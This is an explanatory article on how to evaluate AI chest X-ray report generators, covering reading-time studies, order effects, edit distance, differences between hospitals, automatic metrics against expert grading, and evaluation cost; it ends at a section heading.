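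Researchers can avoid this by having each radiologist work both with and without AI. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) did so in a proof-of-concept study, *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*. Three radiologists in Munich each reported the same 50 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR twice, once with AI and once without. The tool first listed likely findings for the radiologist to adjust, then suggested how to continue the report as the radiologist typed, rather than supplying a finished draft. The radiologist could press Tab to accept a suggestion or ignore it and keep typing.

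| Radiologist | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Change | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified, 8 years' experience | 72.0 | 52.4 | −27% | 68% |
| Resident, 4 years | 142.6 | 126.7 | −11% | 66% |
| Resident, 3 years | 133.9 | 146.5 | +9% | 41% |

Only the board-certified radiologist saved a statistically significant amount of time. Pellegrini and colleagues report an overall time saving of 7.8% (p = 0.08). Weighting the radiologists equally would give 6.6%, so the overall figure seems to include fewer reports from the resident who became slower. In a questionnaire, all three radiologists agreed that the tool had improved their writing speed, including that resident, who gave it 4 out of 5. Researchers should therefore time radiologists rather than rely on their impressions.

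They should also say what they timed. This study measured the time from the first keystroke to the last, which leaves out any time a radiologist spent looking at the X-ray before typing. It may also leave out the time spent checking the suggested findings, which radiologists had to do only with AI. In the Janus-Pro-CXR study, timing started when the resident opened the case, which is closer to what a hospital would want to know.

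No clinician graded the reports. Pellegrini and colleagues used automatic metrics to compare them with the original MIMIC-CXR reports and concluded that quality was stable. Word overlap rose slightly with AI, while the CheXbert F1 score for findings fell from 0.40 to 0.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in overlap may only mean that the suggestions resembled the wording of MIMIC-CXR reports, so it doesn't establish that the reports stayed as accurate.

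### Order effects and washout

A radiologist who reads an X-ray for the second time may remember it, and will then be faster whether or not AI helps. If every assisted reading came second, this order effect would make the tool seem to save more time than it does.

Pellegrini and colleagues counterbalanced the order, so that assisted and unassisted readings were equally likely to come first. Suppose the tool really saves *s* seconds, and a second reading is faster by *r*ᵤ seconds if the first was unassisted and by *r*ₐ seconds if it was assisted. In a counterbalanced study, the measured saving is

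$$s+\tfrac{1}{2}(r_u-r_a)$$

If memory helps equally in both orders, the second term disappears. But a radiologist who first reads a case with AI may reuse the tool's findings and phrases in the second reading. If the true saving is 10 seconds, *r*ᵤ is 20 and *r*ₐ is 30, the measured saving is only 5 seconds. Without counterbalancing, if every assisted reading came second, it would be 30 seconds. Carry-over affects quality too. If AI points out a nodule in the first reading, the radiologist will probably report it in the second, so the study will underestimate how much the tool helps.

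Researchers can reduce carry-over with a washout period, a gap between the two readings long enough for the radiologist to forget the case. They often leave several weeks. Pellegrini and colleagues spread the sessions over several days but set no formal washout, and a radiologist could easily remember an unusual X-ray for that long.

Another solution is to divide the cases so that nobody reads the same one twice:

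| | X-rays 1–50 | X-rays 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | With draft | Without draft |
| Radiologist B | Without draft | With draft |

Each X-ray then has one assisted and one unassisted report, and each radiologist writes both kinds. Researchers would repeat this with many pairs of radiologists. They would also alternate short blocks of assisted and unassisted reading, because people tire during a session and get better at using a new tool.

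To see which cases benefit most from AI, Pellegrini and colleagues divided the reports by how long they had taken without it. AI saved 18% of the time on the longer reports but added 13% on the shorter ones, and the researchers conclude that the benefit may grow with complexity. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern even if the tool were useless. Some reports take unusually long because the phone rings or the radiologist is tired, and those reports will tend to go faster on another occasion.

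It is better to sort cases by something other than the time being compared, such as the number of findings. When Pellegrini and colleagues sorted X-rays this way, drafts saved the largest share of time, about 23%, on those with a single finding. In the Janus-Pro-CXR study, drafts cut the time by 16.4% on X-rays with three or more findings and by 18.3% overall. Neither result suggests that drafts save a larger share of time on complex cases.

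### Why edit distance is a poor measure of draft quality

Software can record every change a radiologist makes to a draft, so researchers can judge the draft by how little editing it needed. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers can count these edits by letter or by word, and often divide the total by the length of the text so that long and short reports are comparable.

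Take an invented draft of nine words, "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal."

| What the radiologist does | Edit distance in words | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "left" to "right", because the effusion is on the right | 1 | Corrects an error that could lead a doctor to put a needle into the wrong side |
| Replaces "Heart size normal" with "The cardiac silhouette is within normal limits" | 6 | None |
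| Signs the draft without noticing that the effusion is on the right | 0 | A dangerous error survives |
| Changes "left" to "right" by mistake, when the effusion is on the left | 1 | A dangerous error enters |

The draft that the radiologist changed only for style has the worst edit-distance score, and the draft with the unnoticed error has a perfect one. The edits in the first and last rows have the same distance, although one protects the patient and the other puts the patient at risk.

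Edit distance also depends on who is editing. The three radiologists in Munich accepted between 41% and 68% of suggestions from the same model on the same X-rays. A radiologist with strong preferences about wording will change even a good draft, and one who is in a hurry may sign a draft that needs correcting. If a hospital raises its radiologists' workload and they check drafts less carefully, the average edit distance will fall and the model will appear to have improved.

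The measure can still help researchers study effort, particularly alongside reading time. Even then, a radiologist can dictate a new paragraph in a few seconds but may need a minute with the earlier films to decide whether one word is right.

To use edits as evidence of quality, researchers need a clinician to classify them. An edit can correct an error, add a missing finding, change only the style or introduce an error, and the clinician can also mark whether it matters clinically. These labels make edits more useful as training data, since a model trained on raw edits could learn a radiologist's favourite phrases along with the corrections. The classification also has to cover unchanged text. Someone other than the radiologist who signed the report should check a random sample of the drafts signed without changes, with the X-ray on screen, because remaining errors are hardest to find in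 those drafts.

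## Why results differ between hospitals and countries

The residents in the Janus-Pro-CXR study worked at three Chinese hospitals, and the model's drafts may not help radiologists elsewhere as much. Patients, X-ray images and reporting habits differ between sites. The original reports may be better or worse, the model's training data may fit the new site less well, and different readers will grade the results. Several of these factors usually change at once, so simply comparing two hospitals rarely shows which factor caused the difference in results.

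### What changes from one site to the next

The share of normal X-rays is the easiest difference to allow for. In the Flamingo-CXR preprint by Tanno and colleagues, normal cases made up 20% of the Indian sample but only 10.5% of the American one. Readers judged the generated report equivalent or better in about 85% of normal Indian cases and 53% of abnormal ones. With the American share of normal cases, the overall figure for India would have been

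$$0.105\times85\%+0.895\times53\%\approx56\%$$

instead of 60%. The American figure was 43%, so the share of normal cases explains only about four of the 17 percentage points between the countries. The rest must come from something else, such as the kind of abnormal cases. A patient in intensive care may have four tubes and fluid in both lungs, while another inpatient may have only a slightly enlarged heart.

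Images also differ, and the Indian collection contains scanned films as well as digital X-rays. At Mayo Clinic, Sharma and colleagues removed about 6% of the images as outliers, including noisy, blank and extremely dark ones, before training and testing MAIRA-X. A hospital that runs a model on every X-ray will have to handle some images like these. The software that prepares the images also matters. MAIRA-2 crops each X-ray from the centre, which can cut off the tip of a tube, so the MAIRA-X developers shrank the whole image instead. Researchers could measure the effect of image quality by asking readers to rate each image and comparing results within each quality level.

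Local reporting style strongly affects automatic metrics in particular. Flamingo-CXR's BLEU-4 was 0.72 on the Indian reports and 0.10 on the American ones, and its RadGraph F1 was 0.81 and 0.21 respectively. But its F1 score for findings was slightly lower in India (0.46 compared with 0.52), although these two values are only roughly comparable because they use different labels. The model had evidently learned the stock sentences of the Indian reports, so its high scores there are weak evidence of how well it detected disease. Style also varies within one institution. At Mayo Clinic, about 10% of reports had findings of four words or fewer.

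Results depend on both the original reports and the readers who evaluate them. A model will look better at a hospital where overworked radiologists make more mistakes, even if its own reports are no more accurate. Strict readers find more errors in both the radiologists' and the model's reports, so they may raise both error rates without changing which reports do better. However, a reader who dislikes long lists will penalise some models more than others.

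### MAIRA-2 at Mayo Clinic

MAIRA-2's results at Mayo Clinic show that a model can perform poorly at a new site. Its developers trained it on public datasets from several institutions, including MIMIC-CXR. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on Mayo data, it scored at least 10 points lower than their own model, MAIRA-X, on both ROUGE-L and CheXpert F1 (here the plain average of the scores for 14 findings, on a scale of 0 to 100).

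MAIRA-X's lead over MAIRA-2 was less than half as large on MIMIC-CXR as on the Mayo data. On MIMIC-CXR, MAIRA-X scored 41.3 on ROUGE-L and 47.2 on CheXpert F1, compared with 38.4 and 42.7 for MAIRA-2. MAIRA-X had been trained further on MIMIC-CXR before this test, so both models had learned from that hospital's reports. Only MAIRA-X had learned from Mayo's. Unfamiliar data therefore probably account for a good part of MAIRA-2's weakness at Mayo, although MAIRA-X could also be the better model.

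It is less clear how much of that weakness would matter to a patient. ROUGE-L rewards matching a hospital's own phrasing, and Mayo radiologists often list devices in fragments such as "Mediastinal drains." CheXpert F1 depends less on phrasing, but the labelling software it relies on can also perform differently on reports from a new hospital. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the usual labeller, CheXbert, performed unevenly on the Chinese reports, so the researchers built another. Clinicians at Mayo graded MAIRA-X's reports but not MAIRA-2's. Researchers could separate style from content by rewriting MAIRA-2's reports in the Mayo style without changing any finding, then having radiologists grade both versions.

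### What the US–India comparison can separate

The Flamingo-CXR study kept more factors constant. One model generated all the AI reports, and the same 16 radiologists in India graded reports from both countries using the same tasks. The patients and hospitals still differed. Tanno and colleagues describe the Indian cases as inpatient care and the American cases mostly as intensive care, though they also call the American source an emergency department.

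The model compared badly with radiologists in the US because its American reports contained more than three times as many errors as its Indian ones. The radiologists' own error counts don't explain the result, since on abnormal cases readers found about as many errors in the original American reports as in the original Indian ones.

The study cannot establish why the results differed between India and the United States. The American patients may have been harder to diagnose. The American reports were also more detailed and less templated, and a model that imitates them makes more statements, each of which can be wrong. A short template leaves readers little to correct, and readers could not record most omissions. The model was also trained on about 250,000 Indian cases but only 91,000 American ones. Researchers could test the effect of detail by dividing the number of errors by the number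 of statements in each report. They could test the effect of difficulty by comparing only similar cases, such as patients in both countries with a small effusion and no other abnormality.

The study also cannot show how American readers would have graded the same reports. If the Indian radiologists were generally strict, that would not explain the gap, because they graded both countries' reports. Their unfamiliarity with American reports might explain it, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict, because the model imitated the American style and both the original and AI-generated reports would have seemed foreign. Readers could also mark the American originals' references to earlier X-rays as errors, a known bias in the model's favour.

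A crossed design, in which radiologists from both countries grade reports from both countries, would show whether the gap depends on who is reading. If American and Indian readers found the same gap, their backgrounds could not explain it.

### Five models in one Korean emergency department

Lim and colleagues did the opposite in their 2026 study, keeping the hospital constant and varying the model. They used X-rays from 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a CT scan the same day. Five models wrote reports from the frontal X-ray alone, without training on local data. The models were AIRead (from the Korean company Soombit.ai), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google) and MedVersa (Harvard).

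Three thoracic radiologists graded the five generated reports and the original for every patient. They could see the X-ray but not the source of each report, and the reports came in random order. The table gives the share of readings in each category. RADPEER 3b is the most serious score.

| Source | RADPEER 3b | RADPEER 2b or 3b | Acceptable as it stands | Acceptable with at most minor revision | Hallucination | Clear language |
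|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 58.2% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

The same readers gave 3b scores to Lingshu's reports eight times as often as to AIRead's reports on the same patients. A hospital therefore cannot treat a good result for one report generator as evidence about another.

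AIRead also did significantly better than the radiologists on every measure except hallucinations, where the difference could be due to chance. The junior doctors' strike, which may have made the specialists' reports worse, cannot explain most of this advantage. Only 120 of the 478 patients came from the strike period. Before the strike, when residents wrote most of the reports, the 3b rate was 13.3% for the original reports and 5.6% for AIRead. Even if the specialists had received no 3b scores, the overall rate for radiologists would have been 10.0%, nearly twice AIRead's.

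The concise Korean reporting style is a more plausible influence. Many of the very short original reports left out findings that a longer report would include. CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 patients, and the original reports mentioned it in 16 of them, while AIRead's reports mentioned it in 65. The radiologists probably noticed more of these enlarged hearts than they mentioned, but may not have considered them important in a patient with a fever. A reader could still count the missing finding as a disagreement. AIRead's advantage might be smaller at a hospital where radiologists routinely describe the heart.

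AIRead also more often reported abnormalities that weren't there. It wrongly described an enlarged heart in 89 of the 403 patients without one, compared with seven for the original reports. It found more of the lung opacities visible on CT (200 of 257, compared with 156) but reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33. The Seoul readers evidently accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed opacities, but a hospital where every reported opacity leads to a CT scan might not.

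The researchers also caution that readers used to concise reports may prefer that style. The clarity scores support this only in part. Readers rated Lingshu and MedVersa as clearer than the originals, although their reports were typically 32 and 46 words long. MedGemma's far longer lists scored lowest, partly because the one reader consistently marked them down. But the lists may have helped MedGemma avoid 3b scores, because a report that mentions more possibilities misses fewer findings. MedGemma mentioned an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none.

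Soombit.ai is among the paper's author affiliations, which is another reason for caution despite the blinding. AIRead is also the only one of the five that isn't open-source, so others will find it harder to repeat the test. The ranking comes from a single hospital and needs confirmation elsewhere, preferably by researchers unconnected to any of the developers.

Whether a model outperforms radiologists depends on which radiologists' reports it is compared with, and an earlier study suggests how much this matters. Lim and colleagues cite that study, published by Hong and colleagues in 2025, as their reference for AIRead, so the domain-specific model it tested was probably a version of the same system. Readers in that study accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports without changes. In Seoul, acceptance was 12 percentage points lower for the AI reports but 30 points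 lower for the radiologists' reports, which put the model well ahead. The patients, the readers and perhaps the version of the model also differed, so the radiologists' reports may not explain the whole change.

### Radiologists and oncologists at one cancer centre

Results can also differ between professions within one hospital. At Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, Phadke and colleagues had three groups choose between impressions for cancer patients' CT reports. The four radiologists who wrote the 200 original reports each graded their own 50 cases. Three other radiologists and three oncologists graded 80 cases each. The percentages below are again calculated from the published differences in preference.

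| Who chose | Original | Commercial model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who wrote the originals | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |

Both groups of radiologists strongly favoured the two shorter versions, but the oncologists chose the long one about as often as the others. The oncologists rated the long impressions clearer than the originals (2.92 out of 3, against 2.79) but no more useful (2.69 and 2.68). A hospital that asked only its radiologists would have rejected the general-purpose model, although the doctors who treat the patients might have been satisfied with it.

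The evidence comes from three oncologists at one hospital, and the researchers did not ask them to rate conciseness. Their preferences split evenly overall, but on the cases that two oncologists graded, they agreed on the preferred version somewhat more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha 0.29, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.50). They were therefore not necessarily indifferent, and may have wanted more detail for some patients and less for others. The independent radiologists agreed well on whether an impression was concise (alpha 0.67), but barely more than chance on which one was best (0.03). The researchers gave no training because they wanted to capture each clinician's ordinary judgment.

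The commercial model's success may not transfer to another hospital either. Its maker, Rad AI, trained it on two to five years of reports from each participating radiologist. The general-purpose model, GPT-4.1, received detailed instructions but no examples of local reports. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of a specialised system and a large archive of local reports. A hospital without such an archive might benefit less from the same product.

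Rad AI also funded the study. According to the paper, the company had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. But the lead author, who drafted the manuscript, is a current or former Rad AI employee, as are most of the people who did the statistical analysis. Blinding offers some protection against bias, although the radiologists might have recognised their own style.

### How a hospital can check a published result

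A hospital that is considering a report generator can run a small study of its own before anyone relies on the reports:

1. **Fix the system.** Test the version the hospital would use, with the inputs it would receive in practice, including earlier X-rays if the software can use them. Generate the reports in the background, so that they do not influence patients' care.
2. **Draw local cases.** Take recent X-rays at random from each department that would use the system. Keep the poor images, and count every case in which the model fails to produce a report. Add extra cases of rare but dangerous findings and analyse them separately.
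3. **Use local readers.** Ask radiologists who did not write the original reports to grade both kinds of report without knowing the source. Include referring doctors if they would receive the reports.
4. **Add anchor cases.** Mix in reports that the readers of the published study have already graded, without telling the local readers which ones they are.
5. **Report each site separately.** Give the results by hospital and department before calculating any overall figure. If the Flamingo-CXR researchers had pooled their two countries, 51% of the generated reports would have been equivalent or better, which describes neither the American hospital nor the Indian ones.

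Anchor cases let the hospital separate strict readers from a poorly performing model, because everyone grades the same reports. Suppose that the published study found critical errors in 4% of generated reports, and the local readers find them in 9%. On 120 anchor reports, chosen to include many errors, the original readers flagged 24 and the local readers flag 36. By the local readers' standards, the published rate would be about

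$$4\%\times\frac{36}{24}=6\%$$

Stricter grading then accounts for two of the five extra percentage points, and the other three would come from the patients, the images or the model's fit with the site. But this estimate is uncertain. If the two sets of judgments were independent, the ratio of 36 to 24 would be compatible with anything from about 1 to 2.4, so the published rate could correspond to a local rate of anywhere from 4% to 9%. The hospital would need more anchor cases before it could blame the model. (Analysing the judgments in pairs, report by report, would make the estimate more precise.)

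The calculation also assumes that local readers are equally strict with all reports. They may be harsher on an unfamiliar style, so it is better if readers from the published study grade some local cases in return. Few researchers publish graded reports for others to use as anchors. The ReXVal dataset is an exception, but hospitals can use it only to measure how strictly their readers judge differences between two texts.

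The hospital should compare the generated reports with its own original reports as well as with the published rate. If both sets of reports have high error rates, the cases may be difficult or the readers strict. If only the generated reports have a high rate, the model is probably poorly suited to the site. A local study can detect a serious failure more easily than a small difference. With 200 cases and one reading of each, a critical-error rate of 4.6%, as in the MAIRA-X study, has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A study of that size could detect a rise to 15%, but it could not confirm a gap of 1.7 points between generated and original reports.

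The hospital will need to repeat the check when the model, the scanners or the reporting format changes. At Mayo Clinic, reports changed structure when the hospital moved to a new electronic records system, so Sharma and colleagues had to process the older and newer reports separately.

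## What expert grading shows that automatic scores hide

A hospital could run an automatic metric overnight on last year's X-rays instead of using expert graders, scoring each generated report against the original. A few models have both automatic scores and expert grades, and comparing them shows what the hospital would miss without the experts.

### Stock sentences and high scores

Tanno and colleagues scored Flamingo-CXR's reports in both countries. The last two rows of the table repeat the readers' results.

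| | India | US |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 5.158 | 0.138 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.851 | 0.297 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.805 | 0.205 |
| F1 for findings | 0.463 | 0.519 |
| Generated report equivalent or better | 60% | 43% |
| Errors per generated report, abnormal cases | 0.12 | 0.41 |

CIDEr was 37 times as high in India as in the US, and RadGraph F1 was about four times as high, but the F1 score for findings was slightly lower. The F1 scores for findings use different labels (six conditions that radiologists labelled in India, CheXpert's 14 categories in the US), but they don't suggest that the model was several times better at detecting disease in India.

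Templated text can produce this pattern. Suppose that nine out of ten patients have a normal X-ray and that radiologists describe all nine in the same stock sentences. A program that prints those sentences for every patient, without analysing any image, reproduces nine out of ten reports word for word, so its average ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 are at least 0.9. Its F1 for pleural effusion is zero because it never reports one. CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight, but it still gives a word-for-word copy close to full marks (10 on the usual scale), even if the phrases are common. Flamingo-CXR was better than this program because it did detect disease in India. But most of its Indian training cases were normal, and the text scores cannot show how much of its performance came from interpreting the images rather than repeating memorised text.

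The readers rated the Indian reports higher, in agreement with the text scores. Their grading mainly added a comparison with radiologists. On abnormal cases, the model did slightly better than the radiologists in India and about three times worse in the US. An automatic metric can't show either result, because the original report gets a perfect score by definition.

Human results also help to interpret the F1 score for findings. Two radiologists who labelled the same Indian X-rays scored 0.621 and 0.467, so the model's score of 0.463, which sounds poor, nearly matched one of them.

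Automatic scores can also contradict each other on the same dataset. Among the models for which Tanno and colleagues list each score on the American data, Flamingo-CXR had the lowest CIDEr of seven and the highest F1 for findings of ten. One likely reason is that they removed reports mentioning earlier scans from the training data but kept them in the test data. In one example, the original report says that the patient had been intubated since the previous examination. A version of the model trained without this filter wrote "the patient has been intubated", presenting this as a change from a previous film it had never received. It also described opacities and effusions in both lungs, which the original report called clear. CIDEr still rewards the words that the invented comparison shares with the original, and the filtered version got no such credit because it made no comparison.

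### When the original report is wrong

A generated report that avoids an error in the original report loses points on automatic scores that compare the two. Suppose an X-ray shows a small right pleural effusion, which a CT scan confirms, but the radiologist missed it and wrote, "Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion." Model A writes the same first two sentences, followed by "Small right pleural effusion." Model B repeats the radiologist's report exactly and scores higher.

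| | Model A (correct) | Model B (repeats the error) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Effusion label | False positive | Agrees with the original |
| Errors found by a reader with the X-ray | 0 | 1 |

Something similar happened in the Flamingo-CXR study. An original report described clear lungs, and the generated report described mild pulmonary oedema. The reader thought the original should have mentioned mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels, which is closer to the generated version. A labelling program would have counted the oedema as a false positive. (The generated report also claimed that the oedema had worsened, with no earlier film to compare.)

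A more accurate model does not solve this problem. Suppose that the original reports mention a share *s* of the true cases of a finding, and that a share *v* of their mentions are correct. A perfect model reports the finding exactly when the patient has it. Scored against the originals, its precision is *s* and its recall is *v*, so

$$F_{1,\text{perfect}}=\frac{2sv}{s+v}$$

The original reports would get the same score if graded against the truth. A perfect model therefore scores no higher than the radiologists' accuracy, and a model can exceed that score only by reproducing some of their mistakes.

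In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, CT showed 75 enlarged hearts. The original reports mentioned 16 of them, along with seven that CT did not confirm, so *s* is 0.21 and *v* is 0.70. A model whose findings matched CT for every patient would have an F1 of only 0.33 against those reports. The low score probably reflects the radiologists' concise style as well as their mistakes.

A reference report can distort a score even when it is correct. *Reporting Practice Matters* rewrote reference reports to follow different reporting practices without changing the clinical interpretation, then rescored nine models on four chest X-ray datasets. The scores changed enough to alter conclusions about the models, even with metrics that earlier studies had found to agree well with radiologists. The paper advises hospitals considering a model to use references in their own style, since following local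 conventions may be part of a good report.

Sharma and colleagues scored MAIRA-X's reports against two references. On the Target Set, the reports had a ROUGE-L of 36.0 out of 100 when compared with the original reports, and 96.9 when compared with versions of themselves that readers had corrected. The original reports scored 98.1 against their own corrected versions. The second method inflates the scores of both kinds of report, because readers could correct only what they noticed and were told to leave style alone. But it shows that most of the 64 points missing from the first score came from differences that the readers saw no need to correct.

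Some researchers are trying to avoid the original altogether. *RadRef* (2026) introduces a metric that needs no reference report.

### Rankings that may reverse

Automatic scores and readers may rank MAIRA-2 and MedGemma differently, which could lead a hospital to buy the wrong one. On the American MIMIC-CXR data, Sellergren and colleagues list a RadGraph F1 of 34.6 out of 100 for MAIRA-2 and 30.3 for MedGemma. Sharma and colleagues also report a higher ROUGE-L for MAIRA-2 on that dataset, 38.4 compared with 13.0. But readers in Seoul gave the most serious disagreement score to 24.5% of MAIRA-2's reports and 16.8% of MedGemma's.

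The reversal is only suggestive because the comparisons used different datasets. The RadGraph comparison is also uneven, because MAIRA-2 generated only findings, while MedGemma also generated an impression and had extra training for the task. Sellergren and colleagues warn that the scores may not be directly comparable. In Seoul, MAIRA-2 was not given the earlier images it can use.

The change of hospital could even explain the reversal by itself, since a model's rank can change between datasets without any change in how reports are graded. ReXrank, a public leaderboard, scores models on several datasets with the same automatic metrics and no human readers. In February 2026, MedGemma ranked first on two datasets and in the middle of the table on two others by GREEN, the metric based on ReXVal's error categories.

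Automatic scores and expert readers sometimes agree. The 84-billion-parameter version of Med-PaLM M had a slightly higher RadGraph F1 than the 12-billion-parameter version (26.7 versus 25.2), and radiologists also ranked the larger model's reports above the original reports more often.

A fairer test uses both methods on the same reports, as *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) did for 970 generated reports on 97 X-ray studies. Based on radiologists' assessments, 39.4% of the reports were admissible. Reports with higher CheXbert F1 scores did slightly worse on the radiologists' assessment (a correlation of −0.07). A correlation this weak could be due to chance, particularly with about ten reports per X-ray, but there was no sign that the score identified better reports. Other metrics matched the radiologists' assessment more closely,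 though none well enough to replace the radiologists. The study does not rank models, so it cannot settle the question about MAIRA-2 and MedGemma.

In the MAIRA-X study, readers found fewer problems with the model's reports in the Target Set than in the L&T Set, where every X-ray shows a line or tube. But the model's CheXpert F1, with the labels from all 14 categories pooled, was lower in the Target Set (60.8) than in the L&T Set (70.4). The "support devices" label probably explains this, because it is correct for almost every report in the L&T Set and so adds many easy points. When the researchers gave all 14 categories equal weight, the two sets scored almost the same (46.5 and 46.2).

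### Similar wording and correct facts

*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) tested whether a convincing impression indicates accurate findings. RadVLM, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, wrote findings for 3,000 X-rays from the Indiana University collection, then wrote an impression from its own findings. Alzughaibi scored the findings with RadGraph F1 and the impressions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts even if their words differ.

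The correlation between an impression's BERTScore and the RadGraph F1 of the accompanying findings was 0.18, so one score accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the other. When an impression scored 0.10 higher on BERTScore, the findings scored about 0.03 higher on RadGraph F1, which averaged 0.25.

In one of the published examples, the radiologist described a moderate right pleural effusion. RadVLM reported a large one in its findings, along with a small collection of fluid on the left, and in its impression reported that the right effusion had increased. The model had received only one image, so it had no basis for reporting an increase. The impression still names the correct condition and side, and it reads naturally.

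The weak correlation doesn't prove that BERTScore is bad at judging impressions, because the two scores cover different parts of the report. Both scores also treat the original report as correct, so neither can detect errors in it. The study's clinical evidence comes from one radiologist who reviewed 100 of the generated reports. About 23 missed a subtle or borderline abnormality, six put a finding on the wrong side, and five reversed a negation or changed how certain a finding was. These figures are rough because they come from a single reviewer.

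RadGraph F1 uses the same extraction software on both reports, so a word-for-word copy would score 1 even if the software makes mistakes. The low average of 0.25 therefore reflects real differences between the texts, though some may be harmless. Alzughaibi instead suggests that the software's mistakes prevent even a faithful report from scoring 1.

### Rare harm inside a good average

Sharma and colleagues developed a separate set of scores for lines and tubes. A language model extracts each device's type, tip position and change since the last X-ray, and software compares these details between two reports. Radiologists helped design the scheme and decided which tip positions count as misplaced.

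The table shows scores for the L&T Set, with each report's reader-corrected version as the reference.

| | MAIRA-X | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 categories pooled | 96.9 | 98.8 |
| F1 for placement of all lines and tubes | 80.3 | 93.8 |
| F1 for misplaced lines and tubes | 49.5 | 86.6 |

MAIRA-X does almost as well as the radiologists in the first two rows, but trails them by 37 points on misplaced devices. The researchers attribute the gap to the rarity of such cases in the training data, even though they had included each one twice.

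An average can hide a weakness this large. The Mayo dataset has 0.47 lines and tubes per report, and 8.4% of them are misplaced, which makes about four misplaced devices per 100 reports. If a model got half of these wrong and reports averaged eight sentences, two of 800 sentences would be wrong, and the share of correct sentences would fall by only 0.25 percentage points. The CheXbert score might not change, because its "support devices" label does not include position.

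The readers' averages also did not show the weakness with tubes. Readers accepted almost the same share of sentences in both kinds of report, and even the difference in critical errors does not show that tubes were the problem. An automatic score did show the weakness, but only after radiologists had specified what to look for and corrected the reports.

The extraction software also introduces some error. In the Target Set, the original reports scored only 81 for device type when compared with their corrected versions, although readers had left most of those reports unchanged. This error affects both kinds of report, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 37-point gap.

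### What automatic scores do better

Readers can grade only a limited number of cases, and scores from small samples are less precise. On the 300 X-rays in the L&T Set, MAIRA-X's F1 for misplaced devices, measured against the original reports, was 46.4, with an interval from 32.8 to 59.8. On the full test set of 40,000, it was 47.2, with an interval from 44.3 to 49.8. MAIRA-2 scored 23.8 on the full set, so the researchers could be confident that MAIRA-X was better at this task. Having three readers grade each of those 40,000 X-rays would have taken 120,000 readings per model.

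A fixed metric also gives a report the same score every time, but another panel of radiologists might grade it differently, since only one of the three readers flagged most of the errors in the MAIRA-X study.

Automatic comparison can also catch what readers overlook or have no way to record. In the Flamingo-CXR pacemaker case where only the original report suspected pneumonia, the reader's published correction does not mention that the two reports disagreed about consolidation. A labelling program would have flagged that disagreement. This wouldn't have shown which report was right, but the researchers would have known where to look again.

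Radiologists' error counts can reflect a report's length as well as its quality. *RadRef* reports that their counts in the ReXVal dataset rise with report length (a rank correlation of 0.55 across all reports). Alzughaibi cites correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 between radiologists' error scores and two of the best metrics. A metric can therefore seem to agree with radiologists partly because both are affected by length. *RadRef* reduces this problem by comparing only reports on the same X-ray.

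Newer metrics give more weight to serious errors. In *CRIMSON* (2026), one such metric agreed with three radiologists' preferences almost as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. But the radiologists rated each text against an original report, so the result doesn't show that the metric works when the original is wrong.

### Which decisions each can support

Developers can use automatic scores to compare two versions of a model on the same data, or to detect that an update has made it worse at finding effusions, but the score has to suit the decision. Tanno and colleagues chose the final version of Flamingo-CXR using a variant of CIDEr, which favours text that resembles the original reports. A score for findings, or for a specific hazard such as misplaced tubes, would have better reflected what matters for patients.

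Automatic scores can also help a hospital shortlist models, if it tests them all on its own X-rays and remembers that some may lose points for style. The scores can't show that a model is as good as the hospital's radiologists, or that its reports are safe to use without review. To judge either, the hospital needs readers who see the images and grade the original reports by the same rules.

It can combine the two methods by using a metric to decide which reports the readers see. Suppose that a model writes 10,000 reports and a labelling program finds that 2,000 of them disagree with the original on at least one finding. Readers grade 200 of those and find a clinically significant error in 30, or 15%. They also grade 200 of the other 8,000 and find one in three, or 1.5%. The estimated rate for all the reports is

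$$0.2\times15\%+0.8\times1.5\%=4.2\%$$

About 420 reports had a significant error, and in roughly 120 of them the labels matched the original. If the hospital had sent its readers only the reports whose labels differed, it would have missed those 120, including any in which the model and the radiologist overlooked the same finding.

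## What an expert evaluation costs

Tran and colleagues attribute the shortage of human evaluations to the resources they require. Most of the cost is radiologists' time, which researchers can estimate before they start:

$$\text{Cost}=N\times R\times K\times\frac{t}{60}\times w+F$$

*N* is the number of cases, *R* the number of reports on each case, *K* the number of readers per report, *t* the minutes per reading and *w* the readers' hourly pay. *F* covers reader training, software, data access, and adjudication, in which senior readers settle disputed judgments.

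### Counting the readings

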